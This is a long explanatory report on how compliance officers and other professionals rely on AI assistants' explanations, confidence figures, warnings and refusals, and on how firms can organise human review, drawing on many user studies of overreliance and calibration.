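| One-sided justification | +13.6 | +4.5 |
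| Arguments for and against | +16.6 | +10.0 |

Three of the four displays helped more when people thought they could solve the problem, as one would expect if checking matters. The fourth, the summary, helped less when people thought they could. It may have left out the steps a capable reader would have checked, but the groups are small and this could be noise. People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation.

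In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students visual puzzles that asked for the missing panel of a pattern. These puzzles, too, contain everything needed to solve them, yet written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone. Having the material on the page is apparently not enough if the reader has to translate sentences into shapes. The explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes had trouble counting the shapes.

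The content of the LSAT explanations may matter just as much. The prompt asked the model for a sentence or two about each of the four options, and the students read its unedited text. These explanations are closer to arguments for and against an answer than to a one-sided justification, so the two studies may agree more than they seem to. No group in the LSAT study saw the model defend only its chosen answer, so the two causes cannot be separated.

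Several smaller differences could also contribute. The LSAT students chose their own answers, while participants in the other study only accepted or rejected one. The studies also used different models. And because there were only four wrong answers, one visibly inconsistent explanation could have alerted many students to an error, much as contradictions helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study.

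A compliance answer can resemble either task. If the summary applies a provision's wording to facts about the fund, and the officer has both on the screen, they can check each step as the LSAT students could. If the summary relies on "established supervisory practice", the officer is like a school-leaver reading a physics proof. The firm can ask its vendor to link each step to a passage or a fact, so that the officer can see which steps have neither.

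The assistant could also replace the one-sided summary with arguments for and against its answer. These are probably more useful when they are specific. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the answer was correct, and the case against it mostly listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. A compliance officer would learn little from a warning that the exemption "may have been misread". The assistant would help more by naming the provision under which the duty would not apply, because the officer can look it up. None of these studies tested such a display on legal questions.

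### Missing steps and a confident tone

Readers catch some kinds of error better than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one piece of AI reasoning each, about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and planted a single type of error in the rest, then asked the workers directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

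| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. They barely lowered agreement with the AI's verdict, which averaged 4.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 for intact reasoning. The team found the same weakness in AI models that looked for the errors, so review by a second model may not solve the problem. Missing steps were also the most common error in the reasoning that models produced on their own.

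People tend to judge reasoning about moral questions by whether they like the verdict, and trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). A compliance officer has a rulebook to go by and should be less prone to this. But legal reasoning often fails because a step is missing, such as considering an exception. The workers also knew they were supposed to look for an error, whereas an officer reading a summary at the end of the day may not think to do so.

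The team also varied the tone by inserting words such as "possibly", "likely" or "definitely". Confident wording reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by nearly 40 per cent compared with neutral wording, but it did not noticeably change how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. A firm that only surveyed its officers about trust would miss this effect. The firm could easily instruct the assistant to drop words like "clearly" and "without doubt" from its reasoning, though the team did not test whether that helps professionals.

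### Traces from a rule engine

Some compliance software does not generate its reasoning as text. A rule engine is a program that applies rules which people have written as explicit conditions. It can print a trace of each rule it applied. With invented rules, a trace for the new fund might look like this:

1. Fact entered: the client is a retail client.
2. Fact entered: the client did not ask for the fund on their own initiative.
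3. Rule 12 applies to retail clients, so the firm must provide a disclosure document before the sale.
4. Exception 12(b) covers sales on the client's own initiative, so it does not apply.
5. Result: the firm must provide the document.

Each line records an operation that the program carried out, so faithfulness, which is a concern with a language model, is hardly one here. The officer can also change the second fact, run the program again and see that the duty no longer applies. This gives the firm a reliable counterfactual explanation of what the result depended on.

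However, the trace is reliable only if the encoded rules are correct and current. If the person who encoded rule 12 overlooked exception 12(b), the program would impose the duty on exempt clients, and its trace would be shorter but just as exact. A rule that the legislature has since amended can cause similar errors. Someone also has to decide whether a client who replied to a newsletter acted "on their own initiative", and the engine accepts whatever that person enters.

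Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that combines the two approaches. A language model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer, so the steps from program to answer are faithful by construction. The method does not work for open-ended questions that can't readily be translated into a program, which probably include many questions about what is "fair" or "appropriate" for a client.

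The guarantee also does not cover the translation. If the model records a professional client as a retail one, every later step will be faithful and the result will still be wrong. An officer using such a system should first check the facts at the top of the trace, then compare the encoded rule with the provision in force.

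## Using confidence statements, warnings and refusals

The last item on the officer's screen is the stated confidence of 90 per cent. The officer could use it to estimate how often answers like this one are right, or to decide which of the day's answers to check first, but a figure that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence statement is to ask the model how sure it is. The model then gives the number it tends to write after answers of that kind, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal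 activity carries a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but its stated confidence barely reflects this signal.

A program can also estimate confidence from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a probability. The method in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. This measures how predictable the wording was, so an answer that states a familiar rule could score very well even if the rule doesn't apply to the client. In a variant, the program asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. Both methods need access to the probabilities, which a firm's provider may not supply.

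Measuring agreement across repeated answers needs no such access. For example, the program asks the same question ten times and reports 80 per cent confidence if eight of the answers match the one on the screen. This method misses errors that have the same cause in every run. If the search returns the same repealed provision each time, all ten answers may give the old deadline.

Finally, developers can train a separate estimator on answers they know are right or wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained one on the internal activity of a small forecasting model. When the forecasting model gave a confidence of 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time, and the estimator's figures were much closer to the model's actual accuracy. The decision models that Demir tested, which return a probability for each option, are also in this category. An estimator can fail on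 questions unlike its training examples. Demir cites a study in which the confidence of Jev, the first decision model, stayed high when the input contained nothing relevant to the answer.

None of these methods is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them on 50 difficult science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement between answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the "True" method), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance, and the paper concludes that none of the three is reliable enough on its own to decide when a model should abstain.

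### Calibration and sorting

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented assistant that has answered 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
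|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| All answers | 100 | 75 | 75% | | ECE = 8.5 points |

Suppose a second assistant gives the same 100 answers but attaches a confidence of 75 per cent to every one. Its calibration error is zero, because 75 per cent of its answers are right. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant figure gives right and wrong answers the same score. An officer with time to check 20 answers would find 11 errors by checking the first assistant's least confident group, but only about five with the second assistant, because the officer would have to pick the 20 at random.

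Discrimination is the ability to sort right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first assistant's AUROC is 0.74, and the rival's is 0.5, which is no better than chance. A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The first assistant scores 0.166 and the rival 0.188.

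A firm should therefore ask its vendor for other performance measures besides calibration error. In Demir's test of legal authority, a model must choose what a cited case decided or answer "none of these". He trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on this test in two ways. Both versions were very well calibrated, with errors of 0.025 and 0.023, but one was right 64 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. The more accurate version was also much better at separating questions with a correct option from those without one (AUROC of 0.89 against 0.78).

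Withholding low-confidence answers also removes valid ones, even when confidence scores separate right from wrong answers fairly well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that published AUROC values, which measure this separation, cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In its example of a well-calibrated signal, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent means discarding more than half of the valid answers.

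### How well current models do

The most accurate model may not give the most reliable confidence estimates. That was the case in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026), which tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true odds of being right.

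A model's stated confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose strongly with accuracy, and that it tracked correctness better in reasoning models than in others. However, overconfidence grew as the tasks got harder, so the figure is less reliable on hard questions, where the officer needs it most.

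Limited evidence on legal questions supports the same conclusion. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and calculated how often each gave a wrong legal conclusion with high confidence. The rate was 31.7 per cent for Meta AI, 15.0 per cent for Perplexity and 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT. These rates depend on both accuracy and confidence, so they do not estimate calibration.

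Demir ran a pilot on 1,000 items in which GPT-6 Luna stated its confidence. When no option was correct, the model still picked one 60 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 91 per cent. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Even so, rejecting every answer with a stated confidence below 90 per cent cut the wrong picks to about the level achieved by using a decision model as a second check. A firm could do the same, but it would need questions with known answers to find the right cut-off for its own assistant.

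### What people do with a confidence figure

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early test with a statistical model, paying 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These workers adjusted their trust according to the figure, but their predictions did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that improving accuracy also requires people to know something the model doesn't. If people struggle with the same cases as the model, those who reject a low-confidence prediction can only fall back on their own poor guess.

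Most assistants show no confidence figure, so readers infer confidence from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 members of the US public read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

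The team then began answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". When they analysed only the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not. When readers overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. The officer is better placed than the people in either study, because the officer can check the rulebook when the confidence figure is low.

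In the experiments described in the previous section, Cohen and colleagues also tested a display of the model's probability for every answer option. On the visual puzzles, participants using this display had the highest accuracy (60.5 per cent) and corrected the largest share of model errors (37.5 per cent), but the differences between displays could be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, students who saw probabilities scored 47.0 per cent, about the same as those who saw only the answer and far below those who read the model's explanations (72.5 per cent). A probability may warn students that an option is doubtful, but they cannot check it against the option's wording.

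### Disclaimers, highlighting and indirect answers

Some designs try to make people more careful without giving a number. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three of them on 400 online workers, who answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw a reminder to verify the information below every piece of advice. Another saw the model's less probable words highlighted in red or pink. A third got an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table gives the results for two difficult LSAT questions:

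| Advice | Accepted right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Ratio of right to wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

The first two columns of figures are close to RAIR and RSR, although the second column also counts cases where the person and the model were both wrong, but in different ways. A ratio of 1 would mean that people accepted wrong advice as readily as right advice.

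Highlighting and implied answers made people resist more wrong advice, but also seemed to make them accept correct advice less often. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). No design improved it on a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. One good result from two tasks is weak support for disclaimers, especially as final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

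Highlighting has a more basic problem, because it marks unusual wording, which may not be where the error is. In the officer's list, it could highlight a harmless "moreover" and leave "professional clients" unmarked, even though the whole error is in that phrase. Participants who saw the advice with highlighting rated it less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it without.

Participants also could not rely on their own sense of certainty. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

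### General and targeted warnings

Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. These notices are easy to add, but a review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In one of the reviewed studies, medical students who saw the standard ChatGPT warning followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not see it.

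A longer warning may only make people warier. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 lay participants to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using language models. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information, particularly when they described health risks. But they did not make participants more confident overall about deciding when to rely on AI. Only those who knew more about AI felt more confident with the cards than with the disclaimer. The study measured attitudes after scripted conversations, so it doesn't show whether the cards help people catch more errors.

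Describing where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three domains. They caution that the evidence is still limited, and none of it comes from compliance work. Even so, an officer can use a warning such as "This assistant often finds the right article but misses an exception in a later paragraph" to decide where to look, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every line of the officer's list. The firm can write such a specific warning only if it has tested the assistant and sorted the errors by type, and it has to update the warning when the vendor changes the model.

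### Refusing to answer

A refusal is the lowest confidence an assistant can express. Demir's main experiment shows how differently models use it. He measured how often each model picked an option when none was correct, and how often it answered "none of these" when a correct option was there. The table shows six of his ten models, in per cent:

| Model | Type | Picked an option when none was correct | Refused when one was correct |
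|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text-generating | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text-generating | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text-generating | 81.1 | 2.6 |

Jev looks best in the first column of figures, but it refused about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Demir thinks text-generating models rarely refuse because their training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

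A firm can make a decision model more or less cautious by setting how probable "none of these" must be to count as a refusal, but this does not guarantee a better result. When Demir set pplx-decider to refuse wrongly as often as Gemini did, it recognised 57.7 per cent of the items with no correct option, compared with Gemini's 62.2 per cent. The test covers only items where a statement from another case replaces the right one. An assistant might do better or worse when the only available authority has been overruled or comes from another jurisdiction.

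The officer should not treat a refusal such as "No applicable provision found" as proof that no duty exists, because the search may have missed the provision. The message would be safer if it listed the rulebooks and dates that the search covered.

### When caution counts as an error

An assistant can also hedge too much. In the EU AI Act challenge described earlier, Virgolin and colleagues asked whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no". Each of the 16 answers was judged three times, and 45 of the 48 judgements were fails. Pharos Labs' answer began with "Not necessarily", which the AI judge explicitly rejected. Answers to a similar question, about systems that detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, received 43 fails. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these results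 may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

The law offers some support to both sides. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* gives turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates among applications as examples of such tasks. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission's guidelines also use structuring data as an example. So "no" is the natural answer to the question about duplicates.

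But Article 6 also makes an Annex III system high-risk whenever it profiles people. A tool that structures job applications by evaluating each applicant's personal traits could well do that. In the harder version of their test, Virgolin and colleagues gave every system an invented conversation before the question, and one of the answers in it explained that profiling removes the exemption. A system that hedged for this reason could lose the mark.

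The hedge is even easier to defend on the question about patterns. The exemption covers such a system only if it is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The question does not mention review, so answering with a flat "no" means assuming a fact the user never gave.

The marking was therefore too strict as a judgement on the law. It is more defensible as a judgement on usefulness, because a user who reads "Not necessarily" and little else can't act on it. "No, unless the system profiles people" would have been better than either version. The benchmark was also inconsistent about clarity. In the standard version of the test, every answer from Pharos Labs, including the one that began "Not necessarily", passed a separate check for clear, unambiguous and non-evasive language.

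Some hedges should count against an answer. One question was about a company that uses a powerful language model to estimate whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email. GPT-5.5 with a basic search replied that this would not normally be high-risk "unless it falls within a high-risk category". That condition is circular, so nobody could use it to find out whether the answer applies to them.

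### What a useful statement contains

The good hedges above each state a condition that someone can check. The officer likewise needs the assistant to say which part of the answer is uncertain, why, and what would settle it.

A single confidence figure for a whole list doesn't show which items are least certain. If a list contains five duties and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent (0.9 to the fifth power). The officer can't tell whether "90 per cent" refers to each duty or to the whole list.

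The reason matters because it determines what the officer should do next:

| Why the answer is uncertain | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The question leaves out a fact, such as how the client heard about the fund | The product team or the client file |
| The search found no passage on an exemption | A manual search of the rulebook |
| The passage may not be the version in force | The regulator's current text and its start date |
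| The rule uses a term that it does not define, such as "own initiative" | Official guidance, or a lawyer's opinion |

For the new fund, the assistant might write: "The disclosure duty applies to retail clients. It is unclear whether a client who replied to a newsletter acted on their own initiative, because the rule does not define 'own initiative'. The regulator's guidance may settle this." The officer can act on this at once by checking the guidance, but could not have acted on a confidence figure of "90 per cent".

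The assistant's description of its doubts still comes from the model, so it may be no more reliable than a stated percentage. The assistant could describe a minor doubt in detail and overlook the exemption that matters. But a compliance officer can check a specific doubt against the rulebook, and the firm can compare the doubts the assistant raises with the errors its reviewers find. Percentages are still useful for deciding which answers to check first, if the firm has tested them on its own questions.

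## Deciding how much to check and how much to automate

An officer can use a tested confidence percentage to rank the day's answers by risk, but still has to decide where to stop checking. Checking every answer in full can take as long as doing the research without an AI assistant, but an officer who skips the check is still answerable for advice that nobody examined.

*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of people who use language models regularly, concludes that a tool saves time only when prompting it and then checking and repairing its output take less time than the old way of working. One participant stopped using language models to find research papers because sifting out the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones.

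### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule covers most cases. An answer is worth checking when

error rate × loss × catch rate > cost of the check.

The error rate is the share of answers of this kind that are wrong, the loss is what an uncaught error costs on average, and the catch rate is the chance that the check finds an error that is there. Here are three invented cases:

| Error rate | Loss | Catch rate | Value of the check | Cost of the check | Worth it? |
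|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €2,000 | 60% | €120 | €60 | Yes |
| 10% | €2,000 | 35% | €70 | €60 | Barely |
| 3% | €2,000 | 60% | €36 | €60 | No |

The second case could describe a hurried reviewer, and the third a better assistant. As assistants improve, checks that used to pay for themselves stop doing so unless they get cheaper or the potential loss is larger. With a 3 per cent error rate and a 60 per cent catch rate, the check pays for itself only if it costs less than €36 or the loss exceeds about €3,333.

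The rule ignores how losses are distributed, which matters in regulated work. An average loss of €2,000 could mean that every error costs about that much, or that one error in a thousand costs €2 million and the rest cost nothing. The rule treats these cases alike, but a small firm might not survive a €2 million loss. The rule also treats errors as independent. If the assistant's index contains a repealed provision, every answer that relies on it will be wrong in the same way, so the losses may come together. But a check that finds the problem once can correct all of those answers, which makes it worth far more than €120.

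Some checks are compulsory regardless of their value, as the duties on lawyers show. An officer who rarely reads the rulebook may also gradually lose the knowledge behind the 60 per cent catch rate. That officer's checks would then catch fewer errors, so the rule would justify even less checking.

### Why people skip checks

People may do a similar calculation themselves, perhaps without realizing it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that accepting wrong advice is often a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking and the benefit of being right against the ease of agreeing.

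The team tested this account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

| What the team varied | Effect on accepting wrong answers |
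|---|---|
| Size of the maze | The highlighted path reduced it only in the largest mazes |
| Form of the explanation | Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than the highlighted path, and no better than no explanation |
| Visibility of the error | It fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw this version |
| Pay for a right answer | It was lower at 50 cents per maze than at 1 cent |

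In the fifth study, participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to read, and on explanations for harder mazes.

A highlighted sentence in a rulebook is a bit like the highlighted path, and a long written rationale is more like the directions. The pay result suggests managers can influence how much people check. A firm that judges its officers by how many answers they clear each day gives them less to gain from checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

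Experience of errors may also affect how much people check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* also surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. However, students who check more will also find more fabrications.

Fok and Weld argue more narrowly in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They consider its faithfulness largely irrelevant for this purpose. Useful explanations resemble solutions to certain computer science problems that are slow to find but quick to check.

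Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. This was also true in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three it was equally true when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known, so the pattern may look cleaner than it is.

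They also point out that a path that crosses a wall must be wrong, but this does not prove that the maze has no exit. Compliance questions have the same asymmetry. The officer can confirm within a minute or two that a cited article imposes a duty. But if the assistant claims that no exemption applies, no single passage settles it, and the officer may have to read the whole chapter.

### Making people think first

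If people skip checks because agreeing is easier, an interface can make agreeing harder. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 US adults, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. One design hid the AI's suggestion until the participant asked for it, another made participants answer first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. The three did not differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them. It shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace:

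| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid almost half of the damage from wrong advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done worse when the advice was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, which implies that accuracy on those questions fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent.

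Asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants gave forcing designs an average of 3.62 out of 5 and plain explanations 3.78, a small difference that could be chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. Forcing has a reputation for being unpopular because people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who thinks professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate such friction better than consumers do. That seems plausible for compliance officers, but it is a guess.

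Results with language models have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before the final review, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

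Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. The two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from participants who did no exercise. In one of the paper's statistical models, the assumptions exercise is associated with less accurate feedback, but that model also reverses the results for faulty and sound drafts, so it may contain a coding mistake. Participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

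Other recent evidence is mixed:

- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.
- *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that showing part of a solution made people accept fewer wrong suggestions than showing no explanation, but that showing all of it worked better still. This fits the cost-benefit account, since withholding part of the solution makes the check more expensive.
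- *VArify* (2026) describes an interface for food science that shows the retrieved evidence before the answer. In a very small study, one participant did inspect the evidence first, but another found the sequence confusing and two sometimes overlooked the button that revealed the answer.

Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions findings that it can worsen automation bias and that physicians suffer from alert fatigue. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory verification can use up scarce time, become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first view. The last risk is greatest when people have to answer before seeing the AI's answer. The physicians described earlier worked this way, and they rejected more than a third of the corrections that would have helped them. A firm should probably reserve forcing for the few answers where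 accepting a bad one would be much worse than rejecting a good one.

### Does verification cancel the gain?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the more efficiency lawyers gain from AI, the more they need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. He reasons that AI models can't distinguish true statements from false ones and that users can't see how the models work, while lawyers must stand by everything they produce. The more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he does not think automated checking solves the problem, because the checking system may have the same two flaws. His summary for general readers, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), calls the argument a hypothesis.

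Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so AI changes where they verify but doesn't create a new duty. It also argues that editing and checking a reasonable draft is faster than starting from nothing, and objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long this work takes. That objection is fair, but the article gives no timings either. In the comments, a lawyer with over thirty years in practice answers that invented cases are different, because it can take a long time to establish that a case does not exist. He adds that checking has to cover what the AI left out.

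The point about omissions may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the officer needs four hours to compile the list of duties by hand. The assistant produces one in a minute, and comparing each duty with its passage takes half an hour, which saves almost three and a half hours. But if the officer also wants to be sure that the list is complete, they may have to search the rulebook almost as they would by hand, and most of the saving disappears. Yuvaraj's argument therefore seems strongest for complete lists and for negative answers such as "no exemption applies", and much weaker for claims that one passage can settle.

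How much to check also depends on the stakes. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts the paradox but considers verification light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Lawfare discusses a report that lists the need for human oversight as one of three bottlenecks that keep AI from reducing legal costs.

Some offices respond by giving the assistant a narrower task. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a public defender's office that tried generative models and concluded that a tool for finding passages suited it better. The office was worried about invented citations, missed nuances, incomplete answers and confidentiality. Lawyers who read the source passages directly have no generated answer to check, but they still have to notice when the search has missed something relevant.

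### Should a person review the answer at all?

Reviewers sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones, which the rule above ignores. If both kinds of error cost the same, the value of a review is

(error rate × catch rate − share of right answers × share of those that the reviewer spoils) × loss.

If the assistant has a 3 per cent error rate and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of its errors but changes 2 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, the corrections save €36 per answer and the new errors cost about €39. The firm would lose money even if the review were free. With a 10 per cent error rate, the same reviewer saves a net €84 per answer, which is more than the review costs.

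There is some evidence that this happens. The physicians ended up about five points below the assistant's own 87.5 per cent. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note that in many studies people with AI did worse than the AI alone. They split the shortfall from the best achievable result into the part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the part caused by following it in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce the first part, but hardly the second.

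The physicians seem to have had both problems, since they rejected many good corrections and accepted some bad ones. Fok and Weld ask whether an AI that far outperforms people should operate independently, since it is arguably naive to treat blind agreement as oversight.

One argument for keeping the reviewer is that someone has to be accountable to the supervisor and the client, and several of the laws described earlier require a person who can intervene. This argument works only if the reviewer examines the answer and doesn't just sign it.

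Average accuracy can hide a type of error that people are good at catching. Imagine 1,000 questions, 40 of them about recently amended rules. The assistant gets all 40 wrong and ten of the others, so it is right 95 per cent of the time. The officer would be right on only 90 per cent of the 1,000, but follows the regulator's announcements and gets 36 of the 40 right. If the officer decides those 40 and the assistant decides the rest, accuracy rises to 98.6 per cent.

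*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that chatbots did well on established contract principles but made confident errors where a 2018 amendment had changed Indian law. An average can also hide a benefit. In a study in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants given a language model's arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall, but they were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. That result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

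A firm should therefore compare its reviewers with the assistant on each type of question. If the reviewers do worse on a low-stakes type, it is hard to justify having them overrule the assistant on those questions.

### Five ways to organise the review

| Arrangement | Explanation it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | The exact passage beside each claim, so that each check is quick | Reviewers approve answers without reading them |
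| Review by stakes | The facts that determine the stakes, such as who is affected and whether the firm can undo the action | Someone misjudges the stakes before anyone has seen the error |
| Random sampling | Enough context for a reviewer who has never seen the question | Rare errors escape the sample, and answers outside it get no check |
| Second automated checker | The claim in doubt, the passage and the reason for the flag | Both systems make the same mistake, or people trust everything without a flag |
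| Automatic action with a right of reversal | A plain notice of what happened, why, and how to object | Nobody notices the error, or it is too late to undo it |

Full review suits a small number of important answers. Its main weakness is that reviewers may come to trust the assistant and accept its wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Any good assistant will produce long runs of right answers, which can build the same trust, so a firm shouldn't assume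 that experience protects its officers.

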